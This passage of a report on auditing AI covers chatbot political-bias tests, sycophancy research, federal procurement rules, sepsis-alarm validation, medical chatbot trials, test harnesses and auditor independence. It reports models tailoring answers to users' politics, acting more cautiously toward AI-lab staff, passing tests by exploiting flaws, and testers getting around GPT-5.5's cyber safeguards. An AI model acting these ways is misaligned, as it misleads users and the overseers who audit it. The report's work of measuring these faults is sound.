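The two tests rank the four developers that both cover in the same order. This is only weak evidence that the tests measure something in common, because chance alone would produce a matching order one time in 24 and the top scores in Anthropic's test are very close.

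The main objection to the Post's test is that it limited the chatbots' answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Few users ask for this, and a model that would normally present both sides may have room for only one. A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 with the same instructions and got roughly the same result. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%.

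The critic also objected to questions whose supposedly right-leaning answer isn't what most conservatives believe, such as the one about military conquest. After dropping every question on which fewer than 30% of either party held the position assigned to it, the critic found that 16% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments and 81% contained both sides. For Claude Opus 4.8, the left-only share was zero, down from 38% under the Post's instructions.

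The word limit can't be the whole explanation, though, since Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into 30 words. An answer can also give both sides and still favor one. When the critic had model judges grade the remaining answers more strictly, 73% of those from GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left. Most of these answers gave right-leaning arguments serious consideration, so they would meet a standard that requires presenting both sides, but not one that requires taking no view.

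The developers' figures and the Post's can all be correct for the same chatbot. A chatbot could write equally good essays for 94 of 100 pairs of opposing requests, but argue only the left-leaning side in 24 of 30 short answers. If one in 1,000 of its real conversations is political, and one in ten of those contains a biased answer, the share of all conversations with a biased answer is 0.01%. Anthropic would report 94%, the Post 80% and OpenAI 0.01%.

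Brookings found similar contrasts in its quizzes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test but repeatedly refused to answer the quiz questions, which were about its own preferences. Grok moved to the right on one quiz but was classified as an "establishment liberal" on another. Gab's Arya, which the company markets as conservative, was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, but half of its answers in the later Post test contained only left-leaning arguments.

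### When the user's politics change the answer

Most of these tests send a question without saying who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether the answers depend on the user's politics. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

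Törnberg and Schimmel first asked each model 1,643 multiple-choice questions with no introduction, which produced 9,858 responses. The questions came from the Political Compass Test (a popular online quiz), a Pew Research Center quiz, and Pew's surveys of the American public from 2017 to 2021. They then selected 587 questions, including the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and asked them under six conditions. One had no introduction. In the others, the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a researcher at one of two politically opposed think tanks, or an academic auditing AI. This added 21,132 responses, for a total of 30,990.

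The wording of the questions never changed. The Republican version simply began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel compared each model's answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers has to move along the scale of options to match another. Suppose the options are "favour", "unsure" and "oppose". Democrats split 60%, 20% and 20%, and Republicans split 20%, 20% and 60%. If a model answers "favour", matching the Democrats means moving 20% of its answers by one step and 20% by two. Dividing by the maximum of two steps puts the distance between 0 and 1:

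distance from Democrats = (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) / 2 = 0.3

distance from Republicans = (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) / 2 = 0.7

The model's answer is therefore closer to the Democrats'. The next table shows the share of the 500 survey questions for which this was true.

| Who the user claims to be | Answers closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Academic auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's result with no introduction |
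| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, all the models except GPT-4o moved from left of centre to right of centre. Repeating the main conditions with 27,000 more queries barely changed the results.

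Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the models guess who is asking and what that person wants to hear. When asked to describe the likely user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 answers. On 30 especially partisan questions, the models predicted that the user wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified user, 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. If they are right, part of the left lean that auditors measure comes from the models adapting their answers to the auditor.

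A model could also treat the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but doubt it is the whole explanation, because the models predicted that a left-leaning answer would be welcome even without an introduction.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that guessing the auditor's identity isn't the main cause of the lean. When the user claimed to be a student doing homework, the answers were almost the same as with no introduction. When the user claimed to be a retiree or an "ordinary American", the distance from Democrats grew by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. So people who don't mention their politics probably get left-leaning answers even if they don't sound like researchers.

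On average, the models moved about eight times as far for conservatives as for progressives. Much of this is because they started on the left. The Democratic share began at 70 to 77 percent, which left only 23 to 30 points for it to rise. The progressive introduction raised it by 10 to 17 points, while the conservative one lowered it by 28 to 62. Relative to the room available, the two effects are much closer in size. The models that leaned further left also tended to move further right (a correlation of 0.80), but six models are too few to conclude much.

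OpenAI found the opposite, that charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI scored how biased a full answer was, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a multiple-choice answer moved. A model that already leans left may need to shift only slightly to write a strongly one-sided answer.

An audit that uses a single prompt covers only one row of the table above. Two chatbots could both score 75% when users don't introduce themselves, but when a user says they are conservative, one might stay at 75% and the other drop to 14%. The audit would report the two as equally biased, although only the second adapts its answers to the user's views.

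Averaging over users can also hide the problem. A chatbot that scores 90% for progressives and 14% for conservatives gives hardly anyone balanced answers, but if there are equal numbers of each, its average is 52%, which looks balanced.

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the user's identity and report the baseline separately from the shift this causes. In a live product, a chatbot can also infer someone's politics from earlier messages or saved memories. A test that starts a new conversation for every question will miss this.

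### Answers about parties and elections

Some political questions have answers that an auditor can check, such as where a party stands on an issue. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) gave three models short passages based on official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked them to explain each party's position. Three smaller models from other developers judged the answers by majority vote, scoring impartiality separately from accuracy and from whether each answer's confidence fitted the evidence. To be impartial, an answer must not praise or criticise the position, add loaded language, present the party's views as fact or soften its wording.

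For the German election, impartiality scored highest of the three qualities, averaging 98%. Appropriate confidence averaged 85%, mainly because the models often sounded too certain when the passage was vague, contradictory or missing. The recurring weakness in impartiality was that models, especially GPT-5.4, softened the parties' wording. This can favour some parties even if a chatbot softens everyone's wording by the same rule, because a party with harsh rhetoric will look more moderate while its rivals look much the same. Peters and colleagues also found that failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, and a high average can hide this variation.

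Other election tests are harder to interpret because they combine different faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure isn't a bias rate because a politically neutral answer that cited a poor source would also count as a failure.

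The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports on a Danish test in which models had to take positions on statements from questionnaires that match voters with candidates. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. Like the American quizzes, this test measures which positions a model takes when pressed, which may not show how well it explains the candidates' positions.

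### What the US government asks vendors to show

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply them. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

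Agencies have to request four things from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a model card or similar summary of the model, system or data;
- guides that help people use the product properly;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A model card may include bias scores, but the guidance doesn't require them. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, may ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance gives the example of tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency may also ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters and red-teaming.

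The guidance doesn't call for an outside audit, even for agencies that choose to ask for more. It also doesn't set a passing score or specify whether models should give equal help, present both sides or take no view. A vendor could submit a 94% score for equal help even if its model argued only one side of most questions in a test like the Post's.

An outside auditor would need internal records to check the rule against intentional bias, since outputs alone don't show what the developers intended. The exception for judgments that the user prompts creates another difficulty. A model that gives conservative answers to a declared conservative might comply, because the user arguably prompted them, even though it answers the same question differently for other users.

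Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its contracting officers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has been drafting a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the March draft would have let the government assess AI systems itself and suspend any that failed. Vendors would then have been checked by an outside party, but that party would have been their customer. The draft also named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that systems must not favour, so the neutrality test would itself have favoured one side of a political dispute.

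GSA dropped that reference in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised draft would require contractors to ensure that models are "developed and monitored" under the two principles and to keep improving how they detect and reduce bias. Contractors wouldn't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. These duties resemble the bank's daily check on its own chatbot, and Crowell & Moring mention no outside auditor who would review the contractors' work.

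## Whether the system and its safeguards work

An impartial system can still be a bad one. A hiring tool that drew names from a hat would select men and women at about equal rates, and the employer would learn nothing about who could do the job. An auditor who examines effectiveness may be testing any of three claims:

- The outputs are accurate.
- Using the outputs improves the result that people care about.
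- The safeguards on the outputs operate as described.

Take a hospital alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The alarm is accurate if the patients it flags are the ones who develop sepsis. It improves results if patients get antibiotics sooner or fewer die, which won't happen if doctors had already noticed the sepsis or ignore the alarm. If the hospital promises that a nurse checks every alert within ten minutes, someone also has to verify that this happens.

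### Epic's sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis alarm in 2018. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

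In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records. The records covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model scored patients every 15 minutes. Its AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

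Most of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria to define sepsis and ignored scores recorded after a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

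Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thought it used a definition that is less useful to hospitals. An auditor who recalculated the AUC from Epic's data using Epic's definition would presumably have confirmed Epic's result.

These figures are for the old version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train on its own patients and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. This time the outside results broadly matched Epic's own AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version did better at all four sites than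 the old one, whose AUC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row matters more than it may seem. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The system caught 60% of those in time, or only 42% of all cases.

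Doctors could also see the new model's alerts during this test. The test counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The model could then get credit for predicting a case it helped create. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates hadn't changed and the hospitals already used alerts from the old version.

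In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by storing the new version's scores for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing them to staff. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Using a different definition at one hospital group thus changed the AUC almost as much as moving between the four health systems did in the other study.

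Not every hospital has moved on. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### Errors in chatbots' answers about the news

Accuracy is harder to grade when the output is a paragraph. In a news test that the startup Forum AI published in May 2026, nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. For Grok, the figure was almost 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

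Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it had built with advice from experts. The company explains in *Introducing NewsBench* that it adjusted its model judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. If this figure applies to factual errors in election answers and the experts are always right, 14% of the grades are wrong. The real error rate would then be 22% if every wrong grade was a false alarm (the reported 36% minus 14%), or 50% if every wrong grade was a missed error. Even the lower rate would mean errors in more than one answer in five, but the agreement rate doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

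The result also depends on what counts as a failure, because a long answer fails if it contains a single wrong date. If a typical answer contained ten checkable facts and each had a 4.4% chance of being wrong, 36% of answers would contain an error. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data, which would help with both problems.

Chatbots scored much better on a different test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six of them 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC News reports in February, and the best were right more than 90% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so the correct answer was among the options and a chatbot couldn't add a wrong date in passing. But Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* notes that accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Auditors should include such questions, because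 people who ask about the news often have a detail wrong.

### Whether accurate outputs help anyone

Wong and colleagues didn't test whether Epic's new alerts save lives, and most studies of such alarms don't test this either. Only three of the 11 studies reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened to patients or their care.

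Some tests of usefulness have had good results. In a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an alert in the record plus an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The study tested the alert and the message together, so a hospital that installs only the alert can't count on the same benefit.

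Whether a tool appears to work can depend on the outcome measured. In Kenya, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes as they write them and displays a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits, with and without the tool, to clinics run by Penda Health. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes, the reductions were 19% and 22%. But patients whose clinicians had the tool were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

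*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

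After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit or no benefit. Its designers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation or death could require more than 100,000 patients. Few auditors could run a trial that large, so they will often have to settle for evidence of better decisions, rather than better patient outcomes, and state this limitation.

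Accuracy can fall even further when ordinary people use a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong. Three language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants described the situations to the models, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. Those participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. Participants who could instead use any other source, and mostly searched the internet, did better.

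The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Still, neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do using the models. An auditor who wants to know whether a medical chatbot helps the public has to watch members of the public use it.

### Safeguards on paper and in operation

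Auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that operated throughout the period under review. Suppose the bank's chatbot must hold any answer that promises a refund until an employee approves it. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would catch such promises if it ran as designed. A control that only searches for the word "refund" would fail this test because it would miss "we'll return your money".

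To test whether the safeguards operated as intended, the auditor asks whether the rule was running all year and whether employees read what they approved. If the bank switched the rule off for ten days during an upgrade, an auditor who checked 25 random days would have a 49% chance of missing all ten. The log of configuration changes would be a better source. To check the approvals, the auditor could look at their timing, since an employee who approved 400 answers in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each.

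Accountants who report on the controls of technology suppliers issue two types of report. A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a "type 2" report also covers how they operated over a period, often six months or a year. In AI, much external work is closer to type 1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, acknowledges that documents describe intended designs and give reviewers a limited view of how safeguards perform under stress. A review of documents can also miss later deterioration in the safeguards.

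In the Kenyan trial, the researchers sensibly used clinicians' logins to restrict AI Consult to one group. A configuration error temporarily gave some of the other clinicians access too, affecting 45 patient encounters before staff corrected it. Someone who had read only the trial's protocol couldn't have known about the error.

A safeguard can also operate as designed and have little effect. AI Consult shows a red alert for critical problems, and clinicians have to acknowledge it before continuing, so a log of acknowledgements would not show whether they followed the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of these alerts, and the experts rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

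For this reason, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside reviewers to examine both a company's processes and the results. The paper treats each as incomplete evidence and doesn't claim to show that better processes cause better results.

### How the test setup changes the result

An auditor of a general-purpose model also has to choose a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out a task. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may complete it in one that saves its progress and retries failed steps.

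OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how the test setup affects a model's score. GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness (the software that runs the model) condensed earlier parts of a long session to keep the relevant information available. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the tests did not establish the most the model could do.

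The right test setup depends on the claim being tested. To estimate the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends the best tools and largest budget a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, the auditor should use the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or set of harnesses) for both. To test a safeguard, the auditor should attack it as hard as the relevant kind of attacker would.

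The Institute did this with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Its experts found a way around them and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that repeated the attack throughout long sessions. The attack worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. If the experts had tried nothing but ordinary harmful questions, a good result would have been evidence only that the safeguards stop careless users.

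A low success rate can understate the risk from a model if attempts are cheap. If a model succeeds at an attack 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, the average cost of a success is $250. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure repeated attempts.

### Why tests rarely prove that a capability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test server can break into that kind of server, but if it fails, the cause may be the model, the harness, the budget or the tester.

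Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a security benchmark. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More trials in the original setup wouldn't have revealed this, because the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often something happens only under the conditions tested, and the new tools and procedure changed those conditions.

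A narrower negative claim can still be reasonable. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that, if the worry is misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. An auditor might report that ten specialists with a million dollars of computing failed to get a working attack from a model. This is good evidence that amateurs would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a state would. It is also poor evidence about a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester found.

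A model can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded successes that relied on such flaws, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Test results can therefore be treated as a lower bound on a model's ability only after someone has checked how the model succeeded.

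Tests of safeguards have a similar limit, since a hundred unsuccessful attacks prove only that those attacks didn't work.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. The research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks from users with different identities and found that they tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The differences were small on average, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). But they could make a model look safer when a lab's own staff test it than when the public uses it. Maurice Chiodo, who audits AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both methods, since deliberate tests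 can cover situations that no user has yet created.

### When a pass stops applying

A pass covers the version, users and setting that the auditor tested. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of election answers in ten US states, makes this easy to check by naming the six models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stating that it used the default consumer versions. After a change, some of the old evidence no longer applies:

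| What changed | Example | What needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Model or surrounding software | A new model, a loosened filter, an added tool | Accuracy and safeguards |
| Users | The public gets a tool that doctors used before | Whether people give it the right information and act sensibly on its answers |
| Setting | Another hospital, country or language | Accuracy, alert thresholds and false alarms |
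| Purpose | A tool that summarised complaints now decides them | Everything, starting with the audit criterion |

Penda built AI Consult so that its underlying model could easily be replaced with any other. Agweyu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o and describe their results as specific to that version. A clinic that installs a current model will probably have a better tool, but it can't cite the trial as evidence of how often the new model gives unsafe advice.

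A change of setting can matter even if the software stays the same. At Emory, about a quarter of the patients whom Epic's model flagged had sepsis. If the model caught the same share of cases and wrongly flagged the same share of patients without sepsis in a hospital where only 1% develop it, about one in eleven flagged patients would have sepsis. Staff there might soon stop responding to the alarm.

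A full external review after every small edit would be impractical. For the bank's chatbot, internal auditors could rerun a fixed set of tests after each software change and call in the external auditor if the results moved beyond a preset limit. If the bank opened the chatbot to business customers, it should commission a new review even if the chatbot still passed every old test, because those tests would not include business customers' questions.

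## Whether the auditor is independent

A bank that hires an external auditor usually chooses the firm, negotiates the fee and decides which systems the auditor can examine. Each of these powers can affect the report, even if nobody lies. An auditor who wants next year's contract might agree to leave out the system most likely to fail, then report truthfully on the rest.

Independence can be broken down into six questions about any auditor:

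- Who selects the auditor?
- Who pays, and does the fee depend on the result?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who grants access, and can they withdraw it?
- Who decides what the public gets to read?
- What other business does the auditor have with the auditee?

*Outsider Oversight* collects evidence on these questions from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one and are less likely to return to a testing station that failed their car. Strict stations therefore lose customers without anyone offering a bribe. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions limits. Similarly, pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives to whom they also sold other services. One study, however, found that such sales could lower the quality of legally required audits but had no effect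 on independent expert reports for takeover targets.

In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were also more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could help, but studies of rotation have had mixed results, and a new auditor has to learn how the company works. In AI, this could take a long time, even just to understand the data behind a large platform's housing advertisements.

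The two audits of hiring tools described at the start of this report show how a company can influence an audit's scope and publicity. HireVue had ORCAA review the documentation of just one of its assessments. It also handled the public announcement and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Pymetrics helped its auditors decide which questions to ask.

### Three hard cases

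An auditor can do well on some of the six questions and badly on others. The table gives typical answers for three kinds of auditor.

| | Consultancy that also sells compliance work | Non-profit that charges no fee | Competitor that tests a rival's public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Auditee | Auditee has to agree | Competitor |
| Payment | Auditee | Donors | Competitor |
| Scope | Negotiated | Negotiated | Competitor |
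| Access | Auditee | Auditee | Same as any customer |
| Publication | Depends on the contract | Depends on the access agreement | Competitor |
| Other interests | Wants to sell more advice | Wants access to the next model | Gains if the rival looks bad |

Suppose the firm that audits the bank's chatbot also helped write the bank's grading rule, which ignores omitted exemptions. To report the problem, the firm would have to admit its own mistake. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this kind of case and points out that the White House accord contains no definition of independence or guidance on handling conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. The objection is sound, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might benefit from stricter rules.

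A consultancy can avoid marking its own work by using a separate team for the audit, but the firm as a whole still has a financial motive to keep the client. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, and its fear of losing a lucrative client probably contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. A firm that sold each client either advice or audits, but never both, would have less to lose from a negative report.

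If a non-profit auditor charges no fee, the company has no payment to withhold. But Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and so may feel pressure to soften their findings. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which do this kind of testing, so the warning comes partly from people with experience of the problem.

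An auditor who relies on a developer for access to unreleased models can feel pressure to soften criticism, even if the company never threatens anyone. This makes favourable reports harder to interpret, since a reader can't tell whether the auditor found little to criticise or wanted to be invited back. A legal right of access would help this kind of auditor more than extra money would, because a donor can replace a lost fee but only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

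A company can test a rival's public product through an ordinary account, without the rival's money or further permission. But it has a stake in the result, so it isn't a third-party auditor as this report defines the term. For example, when Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness, it gave Claude standing instructions that GPT-5 and Gemini didn't have, though others can rerun the test under equal conditions.

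Evidence from a competitor is most useful when readers can check it without trusting the competitor. Competitors have a reason to look for faults, which might make a clean result more convincing, but two companies that test each other regularly could both decide to be lenient. Competitors can also rarely do more than black-box tests, because deeper access could reveal trade secrets.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

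The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court required outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. These rules didn't work well. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, and close to the top of that range for textile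 plants, which made up most of the sample. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, and some said they could buy a report for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

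1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Technical staff from other institutions repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not which visits they would cover.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

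Back-checks can deter false reports even if they cover a minority of visits. With 20% of visits back-checked, an auditor who invented the readings from ten visits would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of a back-check on at least one.

The researchers also did back-checks at plants in the old system, to compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre that ran the study, says that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants breaking the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Overall, 29% of audit reports in the old system falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

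Many of the false readings were just low enough to pass. The next table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors in the new system still reported too many readings in this range, so the reform reduced false reporting but didn't end it.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more accurately at the plants in the new one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply had better auditors. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of random assignment, back-checks and pay, because the new system used all three. These auditors also earned almost twice as much per plant in the new system as the average plant paid in the old one, so they may have reported more accurately partly because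 they could afford to take the measurements.

The plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants, at least temporarily.

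Duflo and colleagues also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations for violations but, in a preliminary analysis, no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this is because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

### How far the result applies to AI

J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar reforms to produce similar results in other audit markets. For AI, this depends on whether the audit market has the conditions that made the reform work in Gujarat.

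Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. More certified auditors volunteered for the experiment than it needed, so the researchers could assign them at random. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time, at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the organisations specialise in different risks. If only two of them can test a model for deception, choosing between them at random won't do much for independence, and the developer will meet the same auditors repeatedly.

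**Repeatable measurements.** In Gujarat, back-checkers repeated the auditors' measurements with the same equipment and procedures. Questions put to an AI system are even easier to repeat, provided the system hasn't changed. But developers may update a model during the evaluation or, without telling the testers, switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. A second auditor could then get different answers even though the first reported honestly.

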